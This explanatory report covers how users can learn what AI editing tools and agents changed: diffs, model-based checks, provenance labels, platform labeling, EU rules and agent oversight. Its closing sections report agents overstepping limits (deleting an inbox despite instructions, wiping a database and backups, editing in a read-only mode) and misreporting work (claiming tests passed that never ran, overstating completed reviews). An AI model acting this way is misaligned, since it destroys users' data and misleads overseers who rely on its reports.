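### Which changes matter to people

A list of every altered leaf in a photo would be useless, so a designer has to decide which changes to show first. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people care about. In the study, 12 people in Australia edited their own photos with a generative tool and were then interviewed with the originals and results side by side.

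Nine of the 12 participants clearly distinguished what a tool may change from what it may not, and they mostly ruled out changes to faces. One woman said an altered face was like "looking at another person", and several Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the tool gave them. Participants were more tolerant of changes to clothes and posture, and freely altered the surroundings. They rated the realism of edits to faces at 2.8 out of 5 and edits to the surroundings at 4.2, where 3 meant as real as the original.

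This suggests listing changes to people first and scenery last, but the same interviews give a reason not to rely on that rule. One woman removed a crowd from a holiday photo, and the tool also removed the pier behind it, which was how she remembered where the picture was taken. Nobody else could have guessed that the pier mattered more than, say, a cloud. Seven participants noticed that they had lost contextual details of this kind.

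Another participant asked the tool to tidy balloons that spelled "Happy Birthday". It misspelled "Birthday" and changed other background details, but she liked the result because it matched her memory of walking into the room. Extended backgrounds got the highest realism rating of any type of edit, 4.4 out of 5, although the tool had invented the added parts. People may therefore be least suspicious of the kind of change that embarrassed Nine News.

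These participants had agreed to change their photos with AI and often wanted something new. Someone who only wanted to crop a picture would presumably accept fewer changes. Twelve people are also too few to establish a general ranking, but their reactions show why the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A program could list changed faces, changed lettering and missing objects first by default, and let users mark anything else they want to protect before the edit.

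### Asking another model to check

A user could also give both versions to an AI model and ask whether the meaning has changed. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested how reliable this is. Kaliutau changed one word or phrase in each of 80 short passages so that the passage made a different claim, for example by turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent".

Four models then compared the original with the altered passage and decided whether it kept the original meaning. In the first condition, only the altered sentence differed from the original. In the second, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage. In the third, the models compared the same rewrites using a checklist that covered changes in facts, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes. The correct answer was always to reject the passage. The table shows how often each model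 wrongly approved it.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Full rewrite | Full rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

All four were much more likely to miss or accept the change when it was part of a rewrite, which is also where people find diffs hardest to read. In one case, DeepSeek approved a rewrite and described the change from "often" to "always" as minor. It had evidently detected the difference, but did not classify it as a change in meaning until the checklist defined what counts as one. Better instructions may therefore help as much as a better model.

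The rewrites probably contained changes besides the planted one, which complicates the comparison. Kaliutau reviewed 24 of them and found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. Extra shifts should have made the rewrites easier to reject, so they don't explain the wrong approvals. But they may make the checklist look more effective than it is, because a judge could reject a passage for some other change and still miss the planted one.

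A checklist could also make a model reject harmless edits. Kaliutau included versions that differed only by an added heading, and the judges accepted nearly all of them, though GLM rejected about 10% when it had the checklist. The study did not include full rewrites that kept the meaning intact, so it didn't measure how often users would get false alarms about acceptable rewrites. All four judges were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. For now, such a checker is useful for finding passages worth reading, but its approval doesn't prove that nothing changed.

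### The tool's own summary

Many tools end a reply with a summary of their changes, such as "I corrected the grammar and tightened the second paragraph." A summary is quick to read, but the model writes it like any other text, whereas software computes a diff by comparing the two versions. The summary may therefore describe only the changes the user asked for. In the e-mail example, "I made the tone more professional" would be true but would not mention the date.

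Users often aren't told what was changed. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,753 requests for revisions in public collections of chatbot conversations. Only 8.8% of the replies stated that the model had removed, excluded or replaced something. The researchers did not assess whether these statements covered everything the model had changed, so the figure does not measure their accuracy.

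The main concern was that such statements can reveal too much. In one conversation, a user who planned to share some code asked the model to remove a password from it. The model deleted the password but repeated it in a comment explaining the change, where anyone who received the file could read it.

Zhang and colleagues had six models write messages, reports and code for another person in 100 tasks. When the user asked for an item and then withdrew it, about half the outputs mentioned the edit. A mention doesn't always reveal the item ("I removed that detail" does not), but another model, acting as the recipient, could work out the withdrawn item from about 13% of the outputs. It did so mostly because of the mentions. In a set of 1,239 outputs, the recipient model recovered 303 items, but only 24 after the researchers deleted the sentence about the edit. When they deleted an unrelated sentence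 instead, it still recovered 293.

The same sentence can therefore help the user or harm their privacy, depending on who reads it. The obvious solution is to keep the summary out of the finished work. In the chat tasks, most of the statements came before or after the document, and delivering only the document cut recovery from 13.7% to 0.6%. Telling the models to return only the document was less effective, reducing the share of outputs that mentioned the edit from 60% to about 27%.

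A safer summary would start from the diff. The software would find every difference, a model would group and describe them, and each description would link to the changed text. The model could still describe a change badly, but the user could check it with one click. The software could also show how many changes the model had left out of its descriptions.

### What checking costs

People who used InkSync's "Verify" button took an average of 44 seconds per check. At that rate, verifying 200 corrections in a thirty-page document would take almost two and a half hours. Most grammar corrections take only a glance, but the time needed to check so many changes explains why people press "Accept all", a button that InkSync also offered. Anyone who presses it without reading the corrections knows no more about what changed than they would after a full rewrite.

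A check is worth making when:

chance of a harmful change × damage it would do > cost of checking

Rereading the original e-mail about chairs takes five seconds and could prevent a missed delivery, but finding a misplaced comma in it isn't worth that time. Although the program can't determine how much harm an error would do, it can make checking faster by grouping routine corrections and showing changes to dates, amounts, names, negations and words such as "probably" one by one.

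St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, drew similar advice from their radar experiments. They recommend that software detect changes automatically, announce them unobtrusively, let people sort them by importance, and provide details without cluttering the main display. These aims can conflict, because showing every detail on the map makes the details instantly available but hides the map. In a related task, people caught up more easily after an interruption when new messages appeared on the map and older ones stayed hidden until people asked for them. An editing program could likewise mark the few most important changes in the document as soon as the result appears and list the rest beside it.

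Any such filter can hide an important change. A rule that ignored small marks, for example, would have hidden the gate in Canmore. Users should therefore be able to open the complete comparison and the original with one click. They can also reduce the number of changes they need to check. A lawyer who wants a contract proofread can use a tool that proposes separate corrections, and reject any that change a number, a name or the word "may". Checking a full rewrite of the same contract could easily take longer than proofreading it by hand.

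## Do labels on finished work say what the AI did?

A diff or difference map helps the person doing the editing, who usually has both versions. Someone who sees the result in a newsletter or social media feed has only the finished work and depends on whatever provenance label comes with it. The label often starts as data the editing program writes into the file. That data can describe an edit in some detail, but viewers never see most of that detail.

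### From the editing program to the viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies, publishes the main standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how a label comes about when a model edits an existing file:

1. The program notes that it opened a file and stores a fingerprint of the original, a short code computed from its contents.
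2. For each edit, it adds the time, the name of the software and a "source type", which states what kind of process made the change.
3. It adds a fingerprint of the finished file and signs the whole record, so that anyone can detect later tampering.
4. A platform that receives the file reads the record and decides whether to show a notice.

The source types come from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. These are the most relevant ones, as IPTC (2024) defines them:

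| Source type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human-edited media | Corrections and enhancements that people make with non-generative tools |
| Algorithmically-altered media | Changes such as sharpening that leave the main content alone |
| Edited using Generative AI | Changes by a generative model, such as filling a gap or extending a picture |
| Created using Generative AI | Media that a trained model produced |

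The list separates ordinary edits from generative ones, and extending a photo clearly counts as generative. But the third type covers both removing a speck of dust and inventing half a person's body. No source type records where a change was made or how large it was.

C2PA's records have a separate field for the region. In one of its examples, an imaginary program removes a tree from a photo. In simplified form, the record is:

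```
opened   original photo, with its fingerprint
edited   1 April 2025, 10:01:30, ExampleGenAI Studio 3.1.0
         source type:  edited using generative AI
         region:       415 × 390 pixels, starting at (320, 85)
         description:  tree removed from the background
```

Display software can use these numbers to draw a box over the altered part of the photo. The same field can point to three paragraphs of a report or four seconds of a song.

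C2PA recommends recording the edited region but doesn't require it, because some editing tools don't work within clear boundaries. When a tool redraws a whole picture, the correct region is the whole picture, which doesn't help anyone find a missing package.

The program also declares the region itself, so the record can be wrong even when its signature is valid. A valid signature shows only who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. If a program records the area that the user painted over, but the model also changes something outside it, as can happen with OpenAI's loose masks, the record will understate the change. A more reliable program would compare the original and edited files and record the pixels that differ.

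A program can also store the user's prompt. A viewer could then compare the requested change with the altered region and see, for instance, that someone asked to patch one corner but the model redrew the entire photo. Prompts may contain private information, so C2PA advises developers to get the user's consent before storing them.

A platform can also misread a detailed record. In another of C2PA's examples, a program opens an existing file and enhances it, but records the enhancement under the source type for work that a model created from scratch. The full list of actions shows that there was an original, but software that checks only the source type could label a retouched photo as AI-generated.

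### How Meta labelled retouched photographs

Meta had a similar problem in 2024. Its Oversight Board had criticised its policy on manipulated media, so the company added a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose files contained industry-standard signals of generative AI. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on pictures that AI had not created. PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

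The label was accurate about the speck, since a model had produced those pixels, but most viewers would take "Made with AI" to describe the whole photograph.

In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", saying the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". The new phrase no longer suggested that AI had made the picture, but it gave viewers no other information. Meta changed the display again in September, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). It kept the visible label for content AI had created and moved the notice for edited content into the post's menu. A Meta help page still described this arrangement in 2026.

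| Period | Photo with a small generative retouch | Wholly generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | "Made with AI" on the post | "Made with AI" on the post |
| July to September 2024 | "AI info" on the post | "AI info" on the post |
| From September 2024 | Notice in the post's menu | "AI info" on the post |

The first label overstated small edits, but the arrangement that replaced it can make a large edit seem minor. A photo with one retouched speck and a photo with an invented skirt, like the one Nine News broadcast, get the same notice if their files identify both as generative edits. That notice is in a menu that few viewers have any reason to open.

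Both mistakes come from fitting every edit into one or two categories. A label that only reports the use of AI can be correct and still mislead viewers about how much changed. The "made with AI" label on the Vancouver police photo, for example, was accurate but didn't mention the banknotes.

Other labels have the same weakness. Pinterest uses a single notice for pictures "generated or modified with AI", according to CEPIC's *Pinterest uses IPTC metadata to signal AI generated images*. Meta labels images in advertisements made with its own tools if its AI created or "materially edited" them, and gives background generation as an example. This excludes trivial retouching, but a viewer still can't tell whether the AI generated the background or the product.

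During the dispute over Meta's labels, Lee suggested in a newspaper column a sliding scale of disclosure that would treat minor AI edits differently from major ones. This would be fairer to photographers, but someone would have to decide what counts as minor. Naming the edit, as in "AI extended the bottom of this picture", would be simpler. C2PA's records can already hold the information needed to do this. Meta's help page tells viewers that they can learn more about how AI modified a post, but doesn't mention showing them which part it modified.

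It is also unclear how many people notice and understand the labels that do appear. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says that the company counts a view whenever the "AI info" label appears on a user's screen, and counts clicks separately. A view therefore doesn't mean that the user noticed or understood the label.

### What a label does to people's judgement

Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, tested how an AI label affects people's opinion of a portrait and of the person in it. In December 2023, 817 American adults each rated three of 24 professional-looking headshots. Half were real photographs, and half were AI-generated portraits of the same 12 people. A caption said either that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos of the person or that a photography company had taken it. The researchers assigned the captions regardless of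 whether they were true, so they could separate the effect of the label from that of the picture.

The AI caption lowered the rated quality of a picture by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time. The quality rating covered whether the picture suited professional use and represented the person accurately, among other things. The caption had no detectable average effect on how attractive or trustworthy people found the person.

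Across captions, people rated the generated portraits 0.21 points higher than the real photographs. The penalty for an AI caption did not differ detectably between the two kinds of picture, which supports the photographers' complaint. A real photograph wrongly labeled as AI seems to lose about as much as a generated one labeled correctly.

The average also combines opposite reactions to the same label. People who said they knew little about AI gave lower ratings to labelled pictures and to the people in them, while those who said they knew a lot gave higher ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

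All the AI captions in this experiment described wholly generated pictures, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge an "AI-edited" photograph more leniently, or how much of it they would assume a model had changed. Long and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that such assumptions matter, because people's judgements depend partly on how they imagine work labelled "AI-generated" was made. In the same review, they report that people often overlook subtle notices on digitally altered pictures.

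A label can also change what people do with a text. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed how people with relevant expertise revised abstracts for 45 computer science conference papers. The researchers randomly varied whether people received a paper's original abstract or an AI-generated one, and whether they were told its source. Participants earned a reward if reviewers accepted their revision after comparing it with the starting version.

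The researchers had a record of every keystroke from 869 editing sessions. They sorted the edits into four groups: adding text, deleting it, substituting one wording for another, and restructuring whole sentences or longer passages. Among people with at least a master's degree, learning the source changed the mix of edits:

| What people learned | Restructuring | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the abstract | down 16.1 points | up 18.8 points |
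| A person wrote the abstract | up 11.1 points | down 17.7 points |

The figures are percentage-point changes compared with people who edited the same kind of abstract without learning its source. People with less education used the four kinds of edit in fairly similar proportions for both kinds of abstract.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI text. A less emotional explanation is that people who knew a model had written the abstract may have looked for phrases that sounded like AI. The study recorded what people typed but not why. Also, only 37% of the data came from sessions by people with a master's degree or more.

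These editors spent more effort on wording and less on reworking larger passages. If people check AI edits the same way, a label might lead them to replace a few suspicious phrases and overlook a change in the argument. The experiment didn't test this, because it asked people to improve an abstract rather than identify what a model had changed.

### Reasons to avoid a label

A photographer who uses AI to retouch a speck has little to gain from an AI label, which may lower people's opinion of the picture and shows almost nothing about the retouching. The photographer can avoid the label by using an editing program that doesn't record AI use in the file, or by posting a screenshot, which normally lacks the original's metadata. Lee's column described the detection methods of the time as "trivially easy to circumvent". Labels therefore appear mostly on the work of people who leave the record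 in place, and a missing label is poor evidence that nobody used AI.

Platforms' labeling mistakes give users more reason to strip metadata. In September 2026, users reported that Instagram had put its "AI Content" label on photos whose backgrounds they had removed in Canva, while some generated pictures had no label, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). Removing a background need not create any new content. A user whose photo is labeled for that may decide to strip the metadata from everything.

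On December 2, 2026, Meta tightened its labelling rules for Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label realistic AI-generated content, including images, which the help page had exempted. If Meta detects such content without a label, it will limit how many people see it until the creator adds one or wins a review. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that minimally edited images don't need a label. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

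The exemption for minimal edits should cover the photographer who removed a speck. But the rule depends on creators knowing what their tools did. Someone who believes they only made a picture taller will consider it minimally edited and post it without a label. If Meta disagrees, the creator may first learn from its notice about limited reach that a model invented part of the picture.

### Where European law draws the line

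Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not "substantially alter" the input or its meaning.

Article 50 of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's parliament and governments agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, such as signed metadata combined with an invisible watermark. It also proposed separate labels for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content.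 Labeling a retouched photo "AI-assisted" would avoid claiming that AI made it, but viewers still wouldn't know which part AI had assisted with.

An ordinary resize, which only recalculates the existing pixels, needs no mark. It is less clear whether a generative resize needs one. A software company could argue that people have cropped and resized pictures for decades, that the user chose a standard tool, and that every original pixel is still there. Only one of the two exemptions has to apply, so the company might claim the first even if the added material changes what the picture means.

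The argument for marking seems stronger. "Assistive" is an odd description of a tool that generates the lower half of a person's body, and IPTC's definitions already treat extending a picture as a generative edit. A company also can't know whether the next expansion will add a strip of sky or an unbuttoned blouse, as happened with a photo of Elizabeth Laraki. Unless regulators or courts decide otherwise, the cautious choice is to mark every generative expansion.

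Grammar correction can change an argument, as it did in the student's essay on self-driving cars, even though it seems a much clearer case of standard editing. A company could therefore call it standard editing even when it altered the meaning of the input, a kind of change the second exemption does not cover.

None of this guarantees that the person editing learns what the AI did. A machine-readable mark helps people whose software looks for it. Article 50(4) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which under the Act include manipulated pictures of real people that look authentic. A European broadcaster that aired a picture like Purcell's would probably have to tell its viewers, but it could only do so if its staff knew what the tool had done.

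Article 50(1) comes closest to protecting the user. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule fits a chatbot well, but it is doubtful that dragging the corner of a crop frame counts as "interacting" with AI. Even if it does, the provider only has to tell the user that AI is involved, not what it added, such as the new skirt.

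## How can users follow a tool that works across many steps and files?

Cropping a photo takes one command and makes one edit, so comparing the photo before and after shows everything the tool did. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own in files, applications or websites, and familiar programs have begun to include agents. In June 2026, Photoshop's web and mobile versions had an AI Assistant in beta. When a user asks for a new background, for example, the assistant lists the steps and activates the right tools. The user can then do the work by hand or let the assistant do it, according to Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* (2026).

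Other agents work across several accounts. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots, which opened on December 2 to subscribers paying $20 a month, can send e-mail and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update a price list and tell customers. The agent searches the owner's e-mail for the new prices, changes 40 cells in a spreadsheet, uploads the file to a website that converts it to a PDF, and sends the PDF to 60 people. A diff of the spreadsheet shows the 40 changed cells, but not the 60 e-mails, the copy of the file that another company now has, or the private messages that the agent read while looking for prices. No comparison of versions could show that the agent read those messages, because reading a message doesn't change it.

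Agents can also leave small changes where nobody would look. In tests for *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), agents turned off background sounds to make a quiet recording. The recording was fine, but the agents failed to turn the sounds back on.

Users therefore need a mental model of what an agent can reach as well as what it will do to the open document. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from programming. Programmers often keep a list of files that their version-tracking software should ignore. Someone who assumes that a coding agent can't read those files may send sensitive data to an outside company by mistake. Sanchez and colleagues suspect that accurate mental models are harder to form for agents, because agents are opaque, adapt over time and act in many places. Their paper is a workshop proposal, and this is not a finding.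 They add that results from research on mental models are hard to compare because the methods vary so much, from interviews to drawings.

### What twenty edits do to a document

Damage from a long series of edits is hard to measure because the document is supposed to change. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem with a test called DELEGATE-52, which uses pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into a file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each edit starts a new session, so the model cannot rely on having seen the original.

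The test covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, along with related files that the model doesn't need. For each domain, a program extracts the contents of both versions and scores their similarity. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but turning 200 g into 800 g lowers it sharply.

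The researchers put 19 models through ten pairs, or 20 edits in a row. These are the results for the three best:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

On average, these three models lost about 25% of the content, and all 19 lost about half. Python code was the only domain where most models kept at least 98%.

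Simple arithmetic shows how a small loss can grow this large. If every edit preserves 98.6% of what it receives, the share left after 20 edits is:

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75

A loss of 1.4% is about four words in a 300-word letter, which a user could easily miss or forgive.

The actual losses were much less even. Models returned some documents almost perfectly and badly damaged others in a single pair of edits. Drops of at least 10 points, which the researchers call critical failures, account for about 80% of the total damage. For Gemini, a constant risk of 4.7% per pair would produce the 38% in the table (1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.38). A user who finds the first few edits perfect therefore learns little about whether the next one will be.

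Some kinds of damage are also harder to notice than others. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but got it wrong. Those errors can be harder to spot, because a missing ingredient makes an ingredient list shorter, while a wrong amount looks like any other amount.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000. Giving four OpenAI models tools for handling files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average. The models could have used these tools to make small patches, but they still wrote out much of the text themselves. In a small trial with pictures, no image model scored above 65% after two edits.

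Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and says that commercial products can reduce such losses by checking their work. Many of the test's tasks reorganise a whole document, which models do less well than local changes. The scores date from spring 2026, and the models' makers have since released stronger ones. The scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before the test, so the 25% loss is probably too high for the best models at the end of the year.

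### Newer agents and office files

In a more recent test, from September 2026, Wu and Wu (2026, *The Last Mile Is the File*) had three agent products edit spreadsheets, presentations and documents, then checked both the requested changes and everything that should have stayed the same. OpenAI's Codex, labelled as running the model gpt-6-sol, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but in eight of them a hidden worksheet had become visible. A user who checked only the edited cell would not notice, and might send a client a sheet that was meant to stay private.

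In a harder task, another product, WorkBuddy, reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The spreadsheet looked right, but the average would no longer update. None of the three products met every requirement in any of the 50 hardest tasks, each of which involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. This standard is strict because one failed check fails the task, and Wu and Wu warn that their software may reject acceptable alternatives. The eight worksheets are stronger evidence because a comparison of the files confirmed the change.

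### An agent that was told to ask first

An AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Her expectation was reasonable, because a clear instruction looks like a rule. But to a language model, an instruction is more text that influences what it produces, and it can't prevent an action. If the researcher had given the agent read-only access to the mail, it could not have deleted any, whatever the model produced. A user can't tell these two kinds of protection apart by reading the chat.

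Stopping an agent by hand may also take too long. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a company's working database and its backups in about nine seconds.

### Plans shown in advance

A plan lets users object before the tool acts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. A five-step plan in Photoshop is also short enough to read.

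Agents often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with records of what coding agents did in 2,646 real sessions. On average, the agents abandoned 28% of the steps they had stated. Developers were no more likely to correct the work when an agent had strayed further from its plan, so these departures were not necessarily faults. Still, a user who approves a plan and then stops watching will often be wrong about what the agent did.

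There is less evidence on how people use plans. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), several participants wanted to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. A diff of the plan would show this, and it would be easy to add.

### Approving each action

Yan tested whether it is safer for a tool to ask for the user's consent before every action. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks people had assigned and seven went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The table shows how often people said yes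 when asked about some of the seven extra actions.

| Extra action | Asked every time | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People in the first group took about eight seconds per decision. They refused the public post far more often than the phone call, so they were not approving everything by habit. The requests were in plain language and gave details such as the amount or recipient, so confusing wording doesn't explain the approvals. Some extra actions probably seemed helpful, and a person who buys a lounge pass may simply want one. No real money or messages were at stake.

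The second group could have blocked whole categories in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. It is unclear why they then approved more. Some of them joined after the random assignment had ended. Even so, the gap is so large that it is hard to argue that writing one's own rules protects users better. All the groups reported a high sense of control.

Real prompts are often worse than these. Most show a technical command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the action was approved automatically. Some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how common such accidents are.

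Even a careful reader can lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. The shop owner might approve opening a supplier's price list, and later approve an e-mail to customers, without realising that the e-mail includes what the agent found in the list.

### Logs and the agent's own report

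An action log can show things a file comparison can't, such as a message the agent read or a website it visited. But people can struggle to find the important line. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that works in a web browser and displays each step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

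A second study compared summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. A third study tested a new display based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. Each study had only 12 participants, but the findings consistently suggest that a tidy account of the steps can reassure people without helping them check.

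The log can be wrong if the model writes it. One participant in the first study read that an online shopping cart contained three items and believed it, although the cart contained two. In early research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was also describing one action and executing another. A log is more trustworthy when the software that carries out each action records it automatically.

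Most people will read only the tool's final report. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions, and the final reports made a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions. A short report has to leave most things out, but some also included things that hadn't happened. One ended with "All tests pass" although the agent had run none. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work.

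Recent models can also overstate how much work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review large collections of files and write a one-page brief. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable, left 128 reviews incomplete and explicitly overstated what they had done in 87 of them.

Users can miss things even when they watch an agent live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised an agent were generally better at avoiding manipulative website designs, but focused on the agent's path and lost sight of the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live view, and they often missed quick actions.

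### Checking the combined result

A combined diff shows the net change to every file after the agent has finished. It leaves out anything the agent did and then reversed, and anything it did outside the files. It also mixes the changes from every step, so one bad edit may be hard to spot among 19 good ones.

Reviewers can miss mistakes even in short, finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six small tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the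 mistake (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but regular AI users described a similar pattern in interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues. One described checking at first, then deciding, "I can offload this." Checking less makes sense when a tool usually works, but it is a poor way to catch sudden failures like those in DELEGATE-52.

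Software could help by saving a version after every step and flagging any step that changed far more than its instruction seemed to require. If most damage occurs in a few steps, the user would have only a few to inspect. None of these studies tested this approach.

### Undo

Undo is useful because people can reverse an agent's work without understanding it. But they still have to notice that something is wrong, and some actions can't be reversed. The shop owner, for example, can restore the spreadsheet but can't recall the e-mails.

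Irreversible actions are rare but not negligible. In the coding sessions, 1,148 of about 356,000 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders, or about one for every five sessions. An editing program could let an agent make reversible changes freely and stop it only before irreversible ones, so that people see fewer prompts.

Undoing one step in the middle is harder, because later steps may depend on it. Several participants in the browser study wanted to return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. The saved versions also have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. In the Cursor case, the backups disappeared along with the database.

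### Ask, edit or agent

Many AI tools let users choose how much the model may do. The names vary, but a writing program might offer three modes that share one text box. If the user types "The second paragraph is too long", the result depends on the mode:

| Mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask | The model suggests how to shorten the paragraph |
| Edit | The model shortens it in the open document |
| Agent | The model shortens it and may also change a summary in another file |

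The same words have different effects in different modes, which makes mode errors possible. A user who wants advice but has left the program in agent mode will get changes instead, possibly in a file that isn't on the screen. Automatic approval is also a mode, and someone who turned it on for a long job last week may have forgotten that it is still on.

None of these studies counted how often people give an instruction in the wrong mode. The closest result comes from Yan's experiment, where 148 extra actions went ahead in the group that set its own rules. Participants approved 133 of them at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule that the participant had set minutes earlier.

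Software can also act outside the mode the user selected. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) presented participants with a scenario in which a programmer puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into planning mode and expects it only to read files, but it starts queuing edits and commands. The programmer knows which mode is active, so a clearer label would not help. The software has to block changes in that mode, just as read-only access would have protected the inbox.

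Where a program does enforce its modes, it could show what each one allows next to the text box, for example "Can change 12 files and send e-mail". It could also return to the most limited mode after each task, for the same reason that a held pedal worked better than a switch in the text editor experiments. Photoshop's assistant comes close to this, because users see the steps for a request before they decide whether to carry them out themselves or leave them to the assistant.
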